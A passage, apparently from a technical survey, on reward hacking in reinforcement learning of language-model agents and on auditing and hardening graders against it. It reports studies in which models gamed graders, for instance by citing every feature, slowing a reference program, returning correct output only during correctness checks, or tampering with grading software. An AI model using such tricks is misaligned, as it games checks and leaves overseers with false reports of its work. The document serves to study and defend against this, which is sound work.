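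The model receives a request, the policy and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. A good explanation cites the features that determined the decision. A set of features is *sufficient* if their values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is a *minimal sufficient reason* if removing any feature would make it insufficient.

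Let E be the set of features that the explanation cites, and let U contain every feature that belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason. The exact reward combines precision P and recall R:

P = |E ∩ U| / |E|

R = the largest value of |E ∩ m| / |m| over all minimal sufficient reasons m

reward = 2PR / (P + R)

It also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its reward was 0.55.

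Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of degraded grader, each with one fault that real graders might have. Before any training, they tested most of them on prepared explanations of 60 decisions. Some explanations were faithful, while others left out half of the reason, cited every feature or cited only irrelevant ones. The main measure was *selection error*, the probability that the grader gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations with different true rewards. Ties count as one half. A perfect grader has a selection error of 0, and a coin toss has 0.5.

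The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each grader for 150 steps and computed the exact reward alongside. Before this training, the model's true reward was 0.731 on 96 test cases from policies outside the training set. Where the table gives two final rewards, they come from two runs.

| Grader | What it scores | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
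| Exact | Precision and recall | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome-only | Whether the text states the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency proxy | How far the cited features settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall-only | Recall without precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noisy | Exact reward, with a 15% chance of misreading whether the text cites each feature | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
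| Coarse | Exact reward, but with related features merged | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Exact reward for a policy with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | Exact reward, with a language model identifying the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

(The model judge's selection error comes from a second audit, which used the training policies.)

The sufficiency proxy doesn't penalize irrelevant features, so an explanation that cites everything gets a perfect score. In the first run, the model's reported score reached 0.940 while its true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5, but the explanations became slightly shorter, so a monitor that checked only for longer answers would have missed the hack.

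The outcome-only grader failed in a different way. The training method generates eight explanations of the same decision and compares their rewards. If r_i is the reward of explanation i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards, the weight of that explanation in the update is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

The prompt already contains the decision, so usually all eight explanations stated it correctly and earned a reward of 1. Equal rewards provide no learning signal, so training skipped the update in 137 of the 150 steps. The reported score stayed perfect while the true reward drifted down to 0.714.

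Selection error alone does not predict the damage, since the outcome-only grader had the highest selection error but did less harm than the sufficiency proxy. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula that also includes the share u of steps in which the rewards differed:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the selection error, and damage is the loss of true reward compared with training on the exact reward. The constant β was 1.81 for graders that scored too high on average and 0.77 for graders that scored too low. The researchers fitted this formula after the first set of runs. When they rebuilt the experiment in different software, β fell to 0.57 and 0.18, respectively.

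The size of the damage did not replicate either. The sufficiency proxy's harm was 0.218 in the original runs but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten later comparisons. The proxy did harm in all ten, though in three the harm was within two standard errors of zero. The researchers tested several explanations for the discrepancy, including numerical precision and number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it. They trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters because an 8-billion-parameter model did not fit on their hardware.

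Even an exact reward can hide a hack if the formula is too lenient. In tests on real policies from public software projects, the model that had learned to cite almost everything had the highest average score, 0.779, because indiscriminate citation happened to score well on those policies. Its recall was 0.965 but its precision was only 0.702, so reporting the two numbers separately would have exposed the habit.

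### Why false passes and false alarms have different effects

A simple model of reinforcement learning shows how a false pass can grow. Suppose an agent solves a problem honestly with probability 0.1, hacks it with probability 0.3 and fails with probability 0.6. The grader gives 1 to honest solutions and hacks alike, so the average reward is 0.4. If each behaviour i has its own adjustable weight, probability π_i and reward r_i, the average change in its weight is proportional to

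π_i × (r_i − average reward)

This gives 0.06 for honest work, 0.18 for hacking and −0.24 for failing. Hacking earns no more reward than honest work, but its weight grows three times as fast because the agent already hacks more often.

Suppose instead that the grader rejects some correct answers. The agent gives a correct answer in plain text with probability 0.3, and the grader wrongly rejects it. The agent gives a correct answer in a box with probability 0.1, and the grader accepts it. All other answers are wrong. The average reward is 0.1, and the changes are −0.03 for plain text, 0.09 for the box and −0.06 for wrong answers. Training therefore moves the agent toward correct boxed answers, and false alarms become rarer. This happens only if the grader accepts some form of the right answer.

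Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, observed both patterns in models learning arithmetic. When the grader rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, learning slowed, but the models eventually did about as well as with a perfect grader. When the grader accepted wrong answers close to the right number, by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and learning stalled.

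What triggered the false pass also mattered. When the grader accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models mostly kept their correct reasoning and added the word, and their accuracy levelled off below normal. When the trigger was "python", the models wrote Python-like code and made up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy could collapse this way even when the grader's false-pass rate was very low at the start, so a low initial error rate does not show that a grader is safe.

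False alarms can still do harm. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend a grader that scores too low over one that scores too high, and their fitted constants support this when selection error is equal. But their noisy grader scored too low on average and still left the model about as badly off as the sufficiency proxy did. Its errors were random, so the model could not avoid them by changing its style of explanation.

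### Training on a test suite with natural errors

These two groups of researchers planted the errors in their graders. Zhang studied the errors already present in MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems, rewarding some for passing the original tests and others for passing the added ones. Zhang ran each condition five times, for 400 steps each, and registered the main hypotheses and thresholds before seeing the results.

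The weaker tests did little measurable harm. On 292 other problems, the models trained with them scored 0.20 percentage points lower, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the loss. Zhang had chosen 1.5 points in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

The original tests distorted the reward, which was 8.37 points higher than with the added tests. Training rewarded 2,821 programs that passed the original tests and failed the added ones. Zhang's audit found that about 48% of these were wrong. The rest mostly reflected faults in the added tests, disagreements over conventions or time limits. The figure had been 69% under the audit's first set of rules, which shows how much such numbers depend on how the programs are checked.

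An audit that took little compute predicted, before training, where the false passes would occur. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per problem from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the added ones. Across problems, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with false passes in training. On problems with at least one such failure in the audit, 45.9% of rewarded solutions were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

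The share of false passes didn't grow during training. Zhang also found no growth when training two other small models for 800 steps, although a modest increase could easily have gone unnoticed in one of those runs. The untrained models already wrote most of the same kinds of wrong programs, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

This looks very different from the growth of padding under the sufficiency proxy. A likely reason is that citing every feature works for every authorization policy, so each update reinforces the same habit. But the gaps in MBPP's tests differ from problem to problem, and a wrong program that passes on one doesn't help with the next. A coding agent with access to its test files, though, has a trick that works on many tasks, so Zhang's result is little reassurance about such agents.

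### Fuzzing a grader before training

Fuzzing means running software on many unusual inputs to expose bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to graders for arithmetic, structured commands to other software, and short programs. Ray wrote faulty and strict versions of each grader, generated answers designed to exploit common faults, and looked for answers that only the faulty version accepted. One faulty arithmetic grader, for example, accepted the first number anywhere in the response as the answer.

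The faulty graders accepted 83% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of the wrong commands and 56% of the wrong programs. The strict versions accepted none, which is unsurprising because Ray designed them together with the test cases. Ray also planted the bugs in the faulty graders, so their acceptance rates do not estimate how often real graders fail.

The experiment better shows how quickly a search can find such faults. A search over a fixed set of answer templates, with access only to the reward, found an exploit of the arithmetic grader within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials and within four in all 100. When Ray repeatedly selected and altered the highest-scoring templates, the average reward reached 0.97, but only 15% of the answers were correct by the strict standard. No experiment involved training a neural network.

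Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. The math-verify library accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray had labelled wrong. The 10 all gave the expected number, but not in the required final-answer format. A stricter checker based on the SymPy mathematics library accepted none of the 60. Both accepted all 40 correct answers, so the extra strictness caused no false alarms in this small sample. A third checker, jsonschema, would have scored perfectly in an audit that recorded only false passes, but it accepted none of 80 wrong commands only because it could not parse any of them.

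### Auditing an oracle before training

A developer can combine these methods into an audit run before the first training update. The audit should test the oracle mainly on the grader's false passes, because the grader cannot detect those itself.

1. Sample several solutions per task from the model that is about to undergo training, and keep those that the grader accepts. Any wrong ones among them are false passes that training would reward from the start.

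2. Add cases with known answers. These should include correct solutions in unusual forms as well as partial, padded and hard-coded ones. Where the task produces data, corrupt the reference's output in known ways. Rajan did this for the graders of 40 scientific tasks and found five that accepted wrong results, including one that gave full reward after invalid values had replaced some of the numbers. Attacks by models had not exposed any of the five.

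3. Label the cases without looking at the oracle's verdicts. Run the code wherever that can settle the question, and ask people about the rest.

4. Calculate the share of the grader's false passes that the oracle rejects, and separately the share of good solutions that it rejects. If the oracle gives scores, calculate its selection error too. Count the cases that it could not process separately, so that they do not look like successful rejections. Small samples leave a lot of doubt: an oracle that catches all of 12 independent hacks could still miss up to 22% of similar ones, at 95% confidence.

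5. If the oracle misses too much, look for a second one that makes different mistakes. Two oracles that each miss 30% of hacks will together miss 9% if their errors are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same ones.

6. Ask a strong model to write solutions that pass both the grader and the oracle while violating the task, and repeat the attack several times. Compare each apparent hack with a reference solution where one exists. Report which model carried out the attack, since Rajan's results show how much the rate depends on it.

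7. Run a short pilot of the training and count how often all attempts at a task receive the same reward. A high count means that the reward will teach the agent very little, even if the average score looks excellent.

8. Repeat the audit with solutions from later versions of the agent, because training changes which mistakes the agent makes. Keep at least one check out of the reward so that training does not select for solutions that pass it.

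## Deciding whether to repair the agent or the grader

When an oracle flags an episode, the developer has to find out what went wrong before changing anything. The flag may be a false alarm, in which case training against the episode would teach the agent to avoid good behaviour. If the hack is real, the grader accepted it, and further training on the same grader would reward it again. Sometimes the task is at fault because its tests don't match its instructions.

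CEGIS is little help in deciding whether to repair the agent or the grader, because it assumes that the specification is correct and that every counterexample is real. CEGAR allows for the possibility that the check itself caused the failure it reports.

### How CEGAR tells real failures from false alarms

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) describes CEGAR, a method for model checking, which means searching a system's possible behaviours for one that violates a required property. The system has states, such as the combinations of values in a chip's registers, and transitions between them. A chip with 500 one-bit registers can have up to 2^500 states, far too many to examine one at a time.

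Abstraction makes the search manageable by merging states into groups. In the abstract model, one group leads to another whenever some state in the first has a transition to some state in the second. Every path of the real system therefore has a corresponding path in the abstract model. If a property has to hold on every path and no abstract path violates it, no real path does either.

The abstract model can also contain paths that the real system cannot follow. Take a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, where the property to check is that it always turns red again. Suppose the abstraction merges green and yellow into "go". Green leads to yellow, so "go" can lead to "go", and the abstract model contains a path on which the light never turns red again. Clarke and colleagues call a false alarm like this, caused by the merging, a *spurious* counterexample.

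The method has four steps:

1. Build an abstract model by merging states that the property and the program's own conditions do not distinguish.
2. Check the property on the abstract model. If it holds, stop, because it also holds for the real system.
3. Otherwise, replay the abstract counterexample on the real system. If the system can follow it, report a real failure and stop.
4. If the system cannot follow it, split one of the groups so that the path disappears, and go back to step 2.

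Suppose a slightly larger system has 12 states, numbered 1 to 12, in four groups of three. It starts in the first group and must never reach the last. The abstract model contains a path through all four groups, so the loop replays that path by tracking every state the real system could be in. From states 1, 2 and 3 the system can reach 4, 5 and 6, and from there only state 9 in the third group. State 9 has no transition into the fourth group, so the counterexample is spurious.

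The abstract model contained that last step only because state 7, which is also in the third group, does lead to the fourth. The real system never reaches state 7, so the split must put 7 and 9 in different groups. State 8 can go with either, because it is unreachable and doesn't lead to the fourth group. In a large system many splits would work, and the best one adds the fewest groups, because a small model is quicker to check. Finding the best split is NP-hard, so Clarke and colleagues use a fast method that finds a good split but not always the best one.

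The loop ends because every split adds at least one group, and there can't be more groups than states. The 12 states in four groups allow at most eight splits, after which each group would contain one state and the abstract model would be the system itself. Real cases can need far fewer, as on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers, where the method found a previously unknown bug after three refinements.

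CEGAR never changes the system that it checks. When the failure is real, the loop reports it and leaves the repair to someone else.

### The grader as an abstraction

A pass-or-fail grader also merges outcomes, sorting the enormous number of ways a coding attempt can end into two groups. In the prime-number example, the three visible tests put the function with hard-coded answers in the same group as one that computes primes. A confirmed hack shows the developer that the "pass" group contains a bad outcome and where to split that group.

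Adding a test that expects 17 for n = 7 would separate these two functions. It would rule out little else, though, because an agent can hard-code a fourth answer. Testing a new random n each time would separate the correct function from almost any short list of fixed answers. The developer could also reject every function that treats particular values of n separately, but a legitimate program might do that for 2, the only even prime.

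In CEGAR, a poor split of the abstract states only slows the loop down. The abstract model includes every real path however the states are grouped, so a passing check can still be trusted. Splitting the grader's "pass" group is riskier because somebody has to decide which part should still pass, and a wrong decision makes the grader fail honest work.

A more serious problem with the analogy is that CEGAR and test suites tend to err in opposite directions. The longer version of the CEGAR paper, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2003), contrasts two kinds of simplified model. An over-approximation adds behaviour to the system, so it can cause only false alarms, while an under-approximation removes behaviour, so it can cause only false passes. CEGAR uses over-approximation, and Clarke and colleagues prove that a suitable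 abstraction never gives a false pass. A test suite is closer to an under-approximation, since it runs a program on only a few inputs.

In CEGAR, replaying the path that comes with a false alarm exposes the mistake. When a grader wrongly passes an episode, it provides no such path, so refinement begins only if something outside the grader flags the episode. Refinement therefore also ends when people stop finding hacks, which may be long before the grader matches the intended task.

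Real graders are not consistently lenient either. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified had graders that rejected correct solutions. A developer could try to make a grader err only through false alarms, as CEGAR does, by having it reject everything it cannot prove correct. These errors become visible when honest solutions fail. But such a grader requires a formal specification, so it is realistic only for some tasks.

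CEGAR is a better model for a monitor that flags suspicious episodes. People can review the flags, and when one is wrong, they can refine the monitor and leave the agent alone. Hacks the monitor misses remain invisible, as they do with a grader.

### The hacker-fixer loop

A grader's output does not show which passes are false, so someone has to look for them. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) begins with an audit of 1,968 command-line tasks from five agent benchmarks. The researchers told three frontier models to pass each task without solving it, and did not show them the grader's code. A model judge then discarded the passing attempts that were honest solutions, which left at least one hack for 323 tasks, or 16%. The researchers checked the first 49 of these by hand and agreed with the judge on all of them.

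Many of the tasks had several unrelated hacks. One asked the agent to set up a virtual display. Different attempts passed by faking the software packages, the running process, or the program that reports the display's settings. A repair that blocks one of these leaves the other two open, so Zhong and colleagues built a loop with three roles, each played by a language model:

1. The hacker tries to earn full reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts, and if all of them fail, the loop ends.
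2. The fixer studies the successful hack and changes the grader to reject it. It can also declare that the attempt was legitimate and change nothing.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly under the changed grader. If it passes, the change stays. If it fails, the loop discards the change and gives the fixer a record of what happened.

We can read this as CEGIS with the grader as the program under construction. The fixer is the learner and the hacker is the oracle. The solver supplies a positive example, which rules out a grader that rejects everything. The hacker can find faults in the grader but can't prove there are none, so the grader may still have faults when the hacker fails to find any.

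Two additions made the hacker and fixer more effective. First, the hacker could read the grader's code, which helped it find less obvious attacks, although the agents to be graded later could not. On one task, which rewarded programs for running faster than a reference, the hacker slowed the reference down and earned a reported speedup of 93,862 times. A stronger model without access to the code failed to find this attack in 49 attempts. Second, the fixers shared their repairs, so a fault found on one task could be fixed on others that used the same grading code.

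Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested the repaired graders with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test they gave the stronger model descriptions of exploits published by others. On KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors, these attacks succeeded 62% of the time against the original grader and never against the repaired one. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which covers varied command-line work, their success rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

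This is partly because the KernelBench tasks all use the same grader, so a repair found on one task protects the rest. The final grader for the task that Zhong and colleagues tested contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Terminal-Bench tasks have different graders and share only some standard code.

The eight published exploits for Terminal-Bench came from human researchers, and all of them tamper with software that the grader depends on. Zhong and colleagues suggest that exploits like these can require creative leaps that current agents miss. If so, the fixer never had the chance to respond to them. The loop worked better against attacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro devised, whose success rate fell from 39% to 17% on Terminal-Bench and from 76% to 0% on KernelBench.

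In some tasks, no change to the grader's code would help. One such task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. The grader runs inside a container, where this looks exactly like ordinary deletion.

The 0% on KernelBench does not prove that the grader is secure. The researchers collected the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the grader, so the attackers never saw whether they had succeeded and could not adapt. An agent in training receives a reward after each attempt and adjusts its behavior in response. The loop's hacker, which could read the code, was also still finding new exploits when the run stopped after 14 iterations.

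### Moving the grader out of the agent's reach

A follow-up from October suggests that much of the trouble on Terminal-Bench came from where the grader ran. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first moved each grader into a separate sandbox and copied over only the files it needed to judge, so an agent could no longer leave altered software for the grader to use. They then ran the hacker-fixer loop, in which the fixer could also narrow the list of copied files.

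"Weak-to-strong" means that a weaker model repairs the graders and stronger models test the repairs. GPT-5.6 Luna repaired the Terminal-Bench graders, and GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked them. The table gives Claude Opus 5's results on 102 tasks, as percentages of individual attempts.

| Version of the graders | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits | Attacks after reading the grader |
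|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolated only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Isolated, then repaired in a loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| Isolated, then repaired once | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| Repaired in a loop without isolation | 91.2% | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |

Isolation alone stopped most of the published exploits, while the loop without isolation stopped very few. This fits the earlier result, in which repairs to the graders made little difference to the same eight exploits. (The two sets of success rates are not directly comparable, since the attackers in the later study were different and saw all eight descriptions at once.)

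The loop helped most when the attacker could read the grader. For the single repair in the fourth row, the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks, then had the fixer address them all at once. This left more faults than the loop did, probably because some attacks become worthwhile only after a repair has blocked an easier one.

In one KernelBench task, for example, the agent had to write a faster program for averaging a large array. Early attacks tampered with the stored reference answers or copied them, so the fixer blocked access to them. The hacker then gave correct results during the correctness check and empty ones during the timing. When the fixer began checking every timed result, the hacker computed the answer once and reused it, which worked because the input never changed. The last repair supplied a new input for each run, and three further attacks failed.

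These graders still have many faults. With access to the code, Claude Opus 5 hacked 71.6% of the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks at least once in three attempts. An agent in training usually can't read the grader, but it may get thousands of attempts with a reward after each, so the low success rates for attacks without hints may underestimate how often it would succeed. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect on training to future work.

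They also report the earlier audit differently, with 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, although the number of recorded hacks is the same. The whole increase is in tasks from the Terminal-Bench family, which overlap between benchmarks, so the two papers may have counted the overlaps differently. The share of hackable tasks is 22% by this count and 16% by the other.

### Checking that a repair works

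A grader that rejects all work cannot be hacked, so a low rate of successful attacks means little by itself. In the KernelBench experiment, Zhong and colleagues saved money by replacing the solver with the reference solution, which had to keep passing after every change. When the fixer blocked the exploits, it also blocked PyTorch's standard function for loading custom code. The reference does not use that function, so it still passed and the loop kept the change. The final grader rejected every honest solution by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.

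In the eleventh iteration, a fixer noticed the problem and narrowed the restriction, but the next two iterations copied the stricter code back from other tasks. After the loop ended, the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that the grader rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let the solution pass. The main result depends on this corrected grader, which accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Opus's and still blocked all the attacks.

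Even with a model acting as the solver on Terminal-Bench, some repairs were too strict. The share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients with those of a reference. The test caught faked results but also rejected honest programs with a reasonable change to the objective.

Zeng and colleagues checked each repair in three ways. A model reviewed the change, the new grader had to accept a stored set of earlier honest solutions, and a solver with no hints had to complete the task again. With these checks, 91.2% of Claude Opus 5's honest attempts passed, compared with 71.2% without them. In one task, the solver exposed a mistake that the stored solutions had missed. All 11 of them passed under the new grader, but the solver wrote a program that needed a file the grader no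 longer received. The fixer added the file to the list of files the grader receives and kept the rest of the repair.

Rajan's audit shows why developers should run these checks instead of asking a model for its opinion. Most of the repair tests that models wrote failed on the reference solution, often for mundane reasons such as a wrong import path. A model judge then read the tests and predicted which would block the exploits. It said yes in 92 cases, of which running the tests could settle 61. The judge was right in only 31 of those. In the other 30, 14 tests rejected the reference and 16 accepted both the reference and the exploit. In one run, the judge considered seven of eight hackable tasks repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

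The audit's own software also failed without raising an error. Some repair runs read the wrong version of a file, so 19 of the 20 exploits they tried to block differed from the confirmed ones.

Good repairs are possible when the requirements are strict. In later work, Rajan counted a repair only if the new test, when run, passed on the reference solution and failed on the wrong one. By this standard, models wrote working tests for 290 of 324 wrong solutions in an open coding agent's training data.

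The supposed hacks need checking too. The first version of Rajan's audit counted 14 SWE-bench Verified tasks as hackable, but in three of them the only passing patches were the correct fix. Checking for such errors corresponds to CEGAR's replay step. A developer who skipped this check and "repaired" the three graders would have made them reject the correct fix.

### Whether graders have to keep changing

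Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) argues in *The Verification Horizon* that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". The team reasons that every grader only approximates what people want, and that training pushes the agent toward cases where the approximation fails. A stronger agent finds more of these cases, so the grader has to improve along with it.

The team's main evidence about hacking comes from a monitor that reads the full record of each episode. Before adding it, the team checked which suspicious behaviours correlated with success on the training tasks. Attempts that tampered with the grading software passed less often than average, probably because earlier precautions had made tampering ineffective. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall. Tests of the final code cannot detect this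 kind of hack, because the copied solution may be correct.

During training, the monitor reduced the reward for actions that matched known shortcut patterns. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model read recent episodes and added new patterns. Averaged over three benchmarks, the agent trained with the monitor passed with a flagged shortcut in 0.56% of attempts, compared with 28.57% for an agent trained without it. The monitored agent passed without a flag in 60.53% of attempts, compared with 40.22% for the other.

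These figures probably reflect a real improvement, but they rely on the monitor to identify shortcuts, so any trick it missed counted as clean. The total pass rate, including flagged passes, was about 61% with the monitor and 69% without it, as we would expect if some of the hacks had become failures without a shortcut.

The experiment also doesn't test the claim that graders must keep changing. It compares an updated monitor with no monitor, so it cannot show whether the updates mattered. A third agent, trained with the original list of patterns throughout, would have helped answer this.

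The hardening experiments support the claim better, since repeated repairs protected the graders better than a single repair did. But they also show that a fixed grader can remain useful for some time, because a weaker model's repairs held up fairly well against stronger attackers that could not read the code. And in Zhang's experiment with short Python problems, the share of false passes did not grow during training even though the tests stayed the same.

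The claim is too strong as a universal rule. A grader that checks a complete formal specification has no gap for a better agent to find, at least in principle, but the software around it can still have flaws. In one of Rajan's tests, an attacker got a proof accepted by disabling part of the proof checker. A reasonable policy is to audit the grader again whenever the agent has become noticeably stronger, and to change the grader when the audit finds a flaw. A drawback of changing it is that rewards from before and after the change are no longer comparable.

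### A procedure for one failing episode

The steps below start with a single flagged episode. The grader may have rejected it, or another oracle may have objected after the grader accepted it. This suggested procedure combines the lessons of these experiments, but it has not been tested.

1. Run the grader again on the saved result. If the verdict changes, look for a fault such as a time limit or a random seed before drawing any conclusion about the agent.

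2. Replay the failure against the intended task. Run the agent's program, compare it with a reference solution if there is one, and read how the agent got its result. Ask a person about whatever this leaves open. If the task never ruled the behaviour out, rewrite the instructions and don't use the episode as a counterexample. The run in which Claude Opus 5 used a planted solution and told the user about it might end here.

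3. If the behaviour was good, leave the agent alone and repair the check that rejected it. Tasks that the agent never passes deserve particular suspicion. The Qwen Team found that these included a much larger share of unclear or badly tested tasks than the ones its model often solved.

4. If the behaviour was bad and the grader rejected it, leave the grader alone. The reward was already right, and the agent needs more training.

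5. If the behaviour was bad and the grader accepted it, stop training on the task and look for evidence that separates the hack from an honest solution. When the evidence is in the record of the agent's actions, give the grader that record. When the agent can tamper with the evidence, move the grader out of its reach. If no available evidence separates the two, drop the task.

6. Write the repair and run it. The new grader must reject the hack and accept the reference, the saved honest solutions and a fresh honest attempt. Then have a strong model attack it, with access to the code.

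7. Apply the repair to other tasks that use the same grading code, and rescore the saved episodes that the old grader accepted. Any that now fail may be further hacks or new false alarms, so each has to go through step 2.

8. Return to the agent. The repaired grader no longer rewards the hack, but the agent's parameters are the same as before, so run the task several more times. If the agent still hacks it, use the episode as a counterexample in training.

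## Choosing which counterexamples to use

In CEGIS, the oracle may return any input on which the current program fails, and there are often many. A developer faces a similar choice when an agent has more hacks than people have time to check, or when the developer can direct a search toward one kind of hack instead of another. The choice can determine whether the learner ever reaches a correct program, and it affects how much work the loop takes.

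### Limits on the size of counterexamples

Jha and Seshia compare four kinds of oracle. They number the possible inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on in order of size, where size might be the length of a program's run.

- An *arbitrary* oracle can return any counterexample.
- A *minimal* oracle returns the smallest one.
- A *constant-bounded* oracle returns only counterexamples below a fixed limit. Engineers who check a design for its first 100 steps and no further are using an oracle of this kind.
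- A *positive-bounded* oracle returns only counterexamples smaller than some positive example that the learner has already received. This resembles the industrial practice of simulating a system for only as long as its known correct runs last.

The theorems are about which families of targets a learner can identify in the limit. They don't say how quickly it gets there.

Small counterexamples are easier for people to debug, but they give a learner no more power than arbitrary ones, because the learner can find the smallest one itself. If an arbitrary oracle returns 50, the learner can go through the smaller numbers its candidate accepts in increasing order, each time asking about a program that accepts only that number. The first number the oracle returns as a counterexample is the smallest. This takes at most 50 extra questions and requires an oracle that answers questions about programs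 the learner constructs just for this search.

A developer can shorten a long episode of cheating by removing files and instructions from the task and checking whether the agent still hacks it. The shorter episode is easier to review, though each check means running the agent again.

Limiting the size of counterexamples reduces what a learner with unlimited memory can achieve. Suppose the possible targets are "accept everything" and, for each k, "accept the numbers up to k". With arbitrary counterexamples, the learner can first propose "accept everything". If that is wrong, the oracle returns a number that the target rejects, and the learner then proposes "accept the numbers up to k", where k is the largest positive example so far. This proposal is correct once the largest number in the target has appeared as an example.

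A positive-bounded oracle never returns anything here, because every number that the target rejects is larger than every number it accepts. The learner has only positive examples to go on, and they can't tell it whether there is a limit that it hasn't reached yet. A constant-bounded oracle with a limit of 100 fails in the same way on every target that accepts the numbers up to 100 or beyond. (Jha and Seshia's own examples for these two results don't quite work, because a learner could identify their targets from positive examples alone. Adding "accept everything" to one of the families repairs both proofs.)

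With limited memory, positive-bounded and arbitrary oracles become incomparable, meaning that each allows a learner to identify some family that the other does not. Surprisingly, restricting the oracle can help, because its replies then carry information about past examples that the learner has not stored. In the earlier example about powers of two, the learner had no record of whether it had seen 64 by the time 48 arrived. With a positive-bounded oracle, it can ask about a program that accepts only 63, which is in none of the possible targets. The oracle returns 63 if it has already given a larger positive example, and otherwise returns nothing. If it returns 63, the learner asks about a program that accepts only 64, and no reply means that 64 is in the target.

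The weakness of bounded oracles is more relevant to agents. An oracle that examines only episodes of up to 50 steps cannot catch an agent that starts cheating when a long task is going badly. A developer who creates test tasks by slightly changing tasks with known honest solutions may never test the agent on the harder tasks, where it has the most reason to cheat.

### How true counterexamples can miss the worst failures

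A constant bound rules out some counterexamples in advance. Without such a rule, an oracle can keep returning true counterexamples forever and never reach the worst ones. Boetius and colleagues prove this with the earlier model, whose output, θ − x, must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1. In that model, the most-violating counterexample, x = 1, led in one step to θ = 1, the smallest value that works.

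Now suppose that the oracle stops at the first counterexample it finds, and that in round N it happens to return

x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2)

This gives the counterexamples 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on. The smallest θ that satisfies all the constraints so far always equals the newest counterexample, so the next counterexample is slightly larger than θ and the model fails again.

| Round | θ at the start | Counterexample | Shortfall there | Shortfall at x = 1 |
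|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.167 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0.083 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/10 | 0.050 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 3/10 | 1/3 | 0.033 | 0.700 |
| 100 | 0.4901 | 0.4902 | 0.0001 | 0.510 |

θ approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, so the model still fails for every x from 1/2 to 1. Yet every counterexample is real, the learner is consistent, and the oracle is a complete verifier. An endless supply of true counterexamples can therefore leave a whole region untouched. The size of the failures is misleading too. Someone who watched only the fourth column would think that the repair was almost finished.

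This is consistent with the theorem that minimal counterexamples add no power, even though the most-violating counterexample is the minimal one if we order inputs by severity. Jha and Seshia's learner can make further queries, while the repair algorithm uses whatever counterexample it gets. Their inputs are also whole numbers, so only finitely many come before any given one. Here there are infinitely many worse inputs between 1/6 and 1, so the learner could never finish checking them one at a time.

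A small safety margin would end this loop. If the learner had to set θ at least 0.01 above every counterexample, θ would rise by more than 0.01 in each round and pass 1 within 100 rounds, though its final value could be slightly larger than necessary. A margin works because it also protects the inputs close to each stored counterexample, so the next counterexample must be farther away. For a neural network, this works only if the output doesn't change too sharply between neighbouring inputs, and repeated repairs could make those changes sharper.

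### What the repair experiments found

In practice, finding the worst counterexample was usually not worth the time. Boetius and colleagues compared two versions of the same complete verifier, one that searched for the most-violating counterexample and one that stopped at the first it found. Both returned one counterexample per round, so the comparison tested the quality of the counterexamples, not their number. The larger test cases were 34 networks for aircraft collision avoidance and 50 separate repairs of a digit-recognition network.

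On these cases, the loop usually needed more rounds but less time overall when the verifier stopped early, and it repaired the network in every case within the three-hour limit. With the most-violating counterexamples, it succeeded in about 82% of the aircraft cases and 96% of the digit cases, and ran out of time in the rest. The repaired networks were about equally accurate either way. On smaller networks, the two versions seldom differed by more than 30 seconds.

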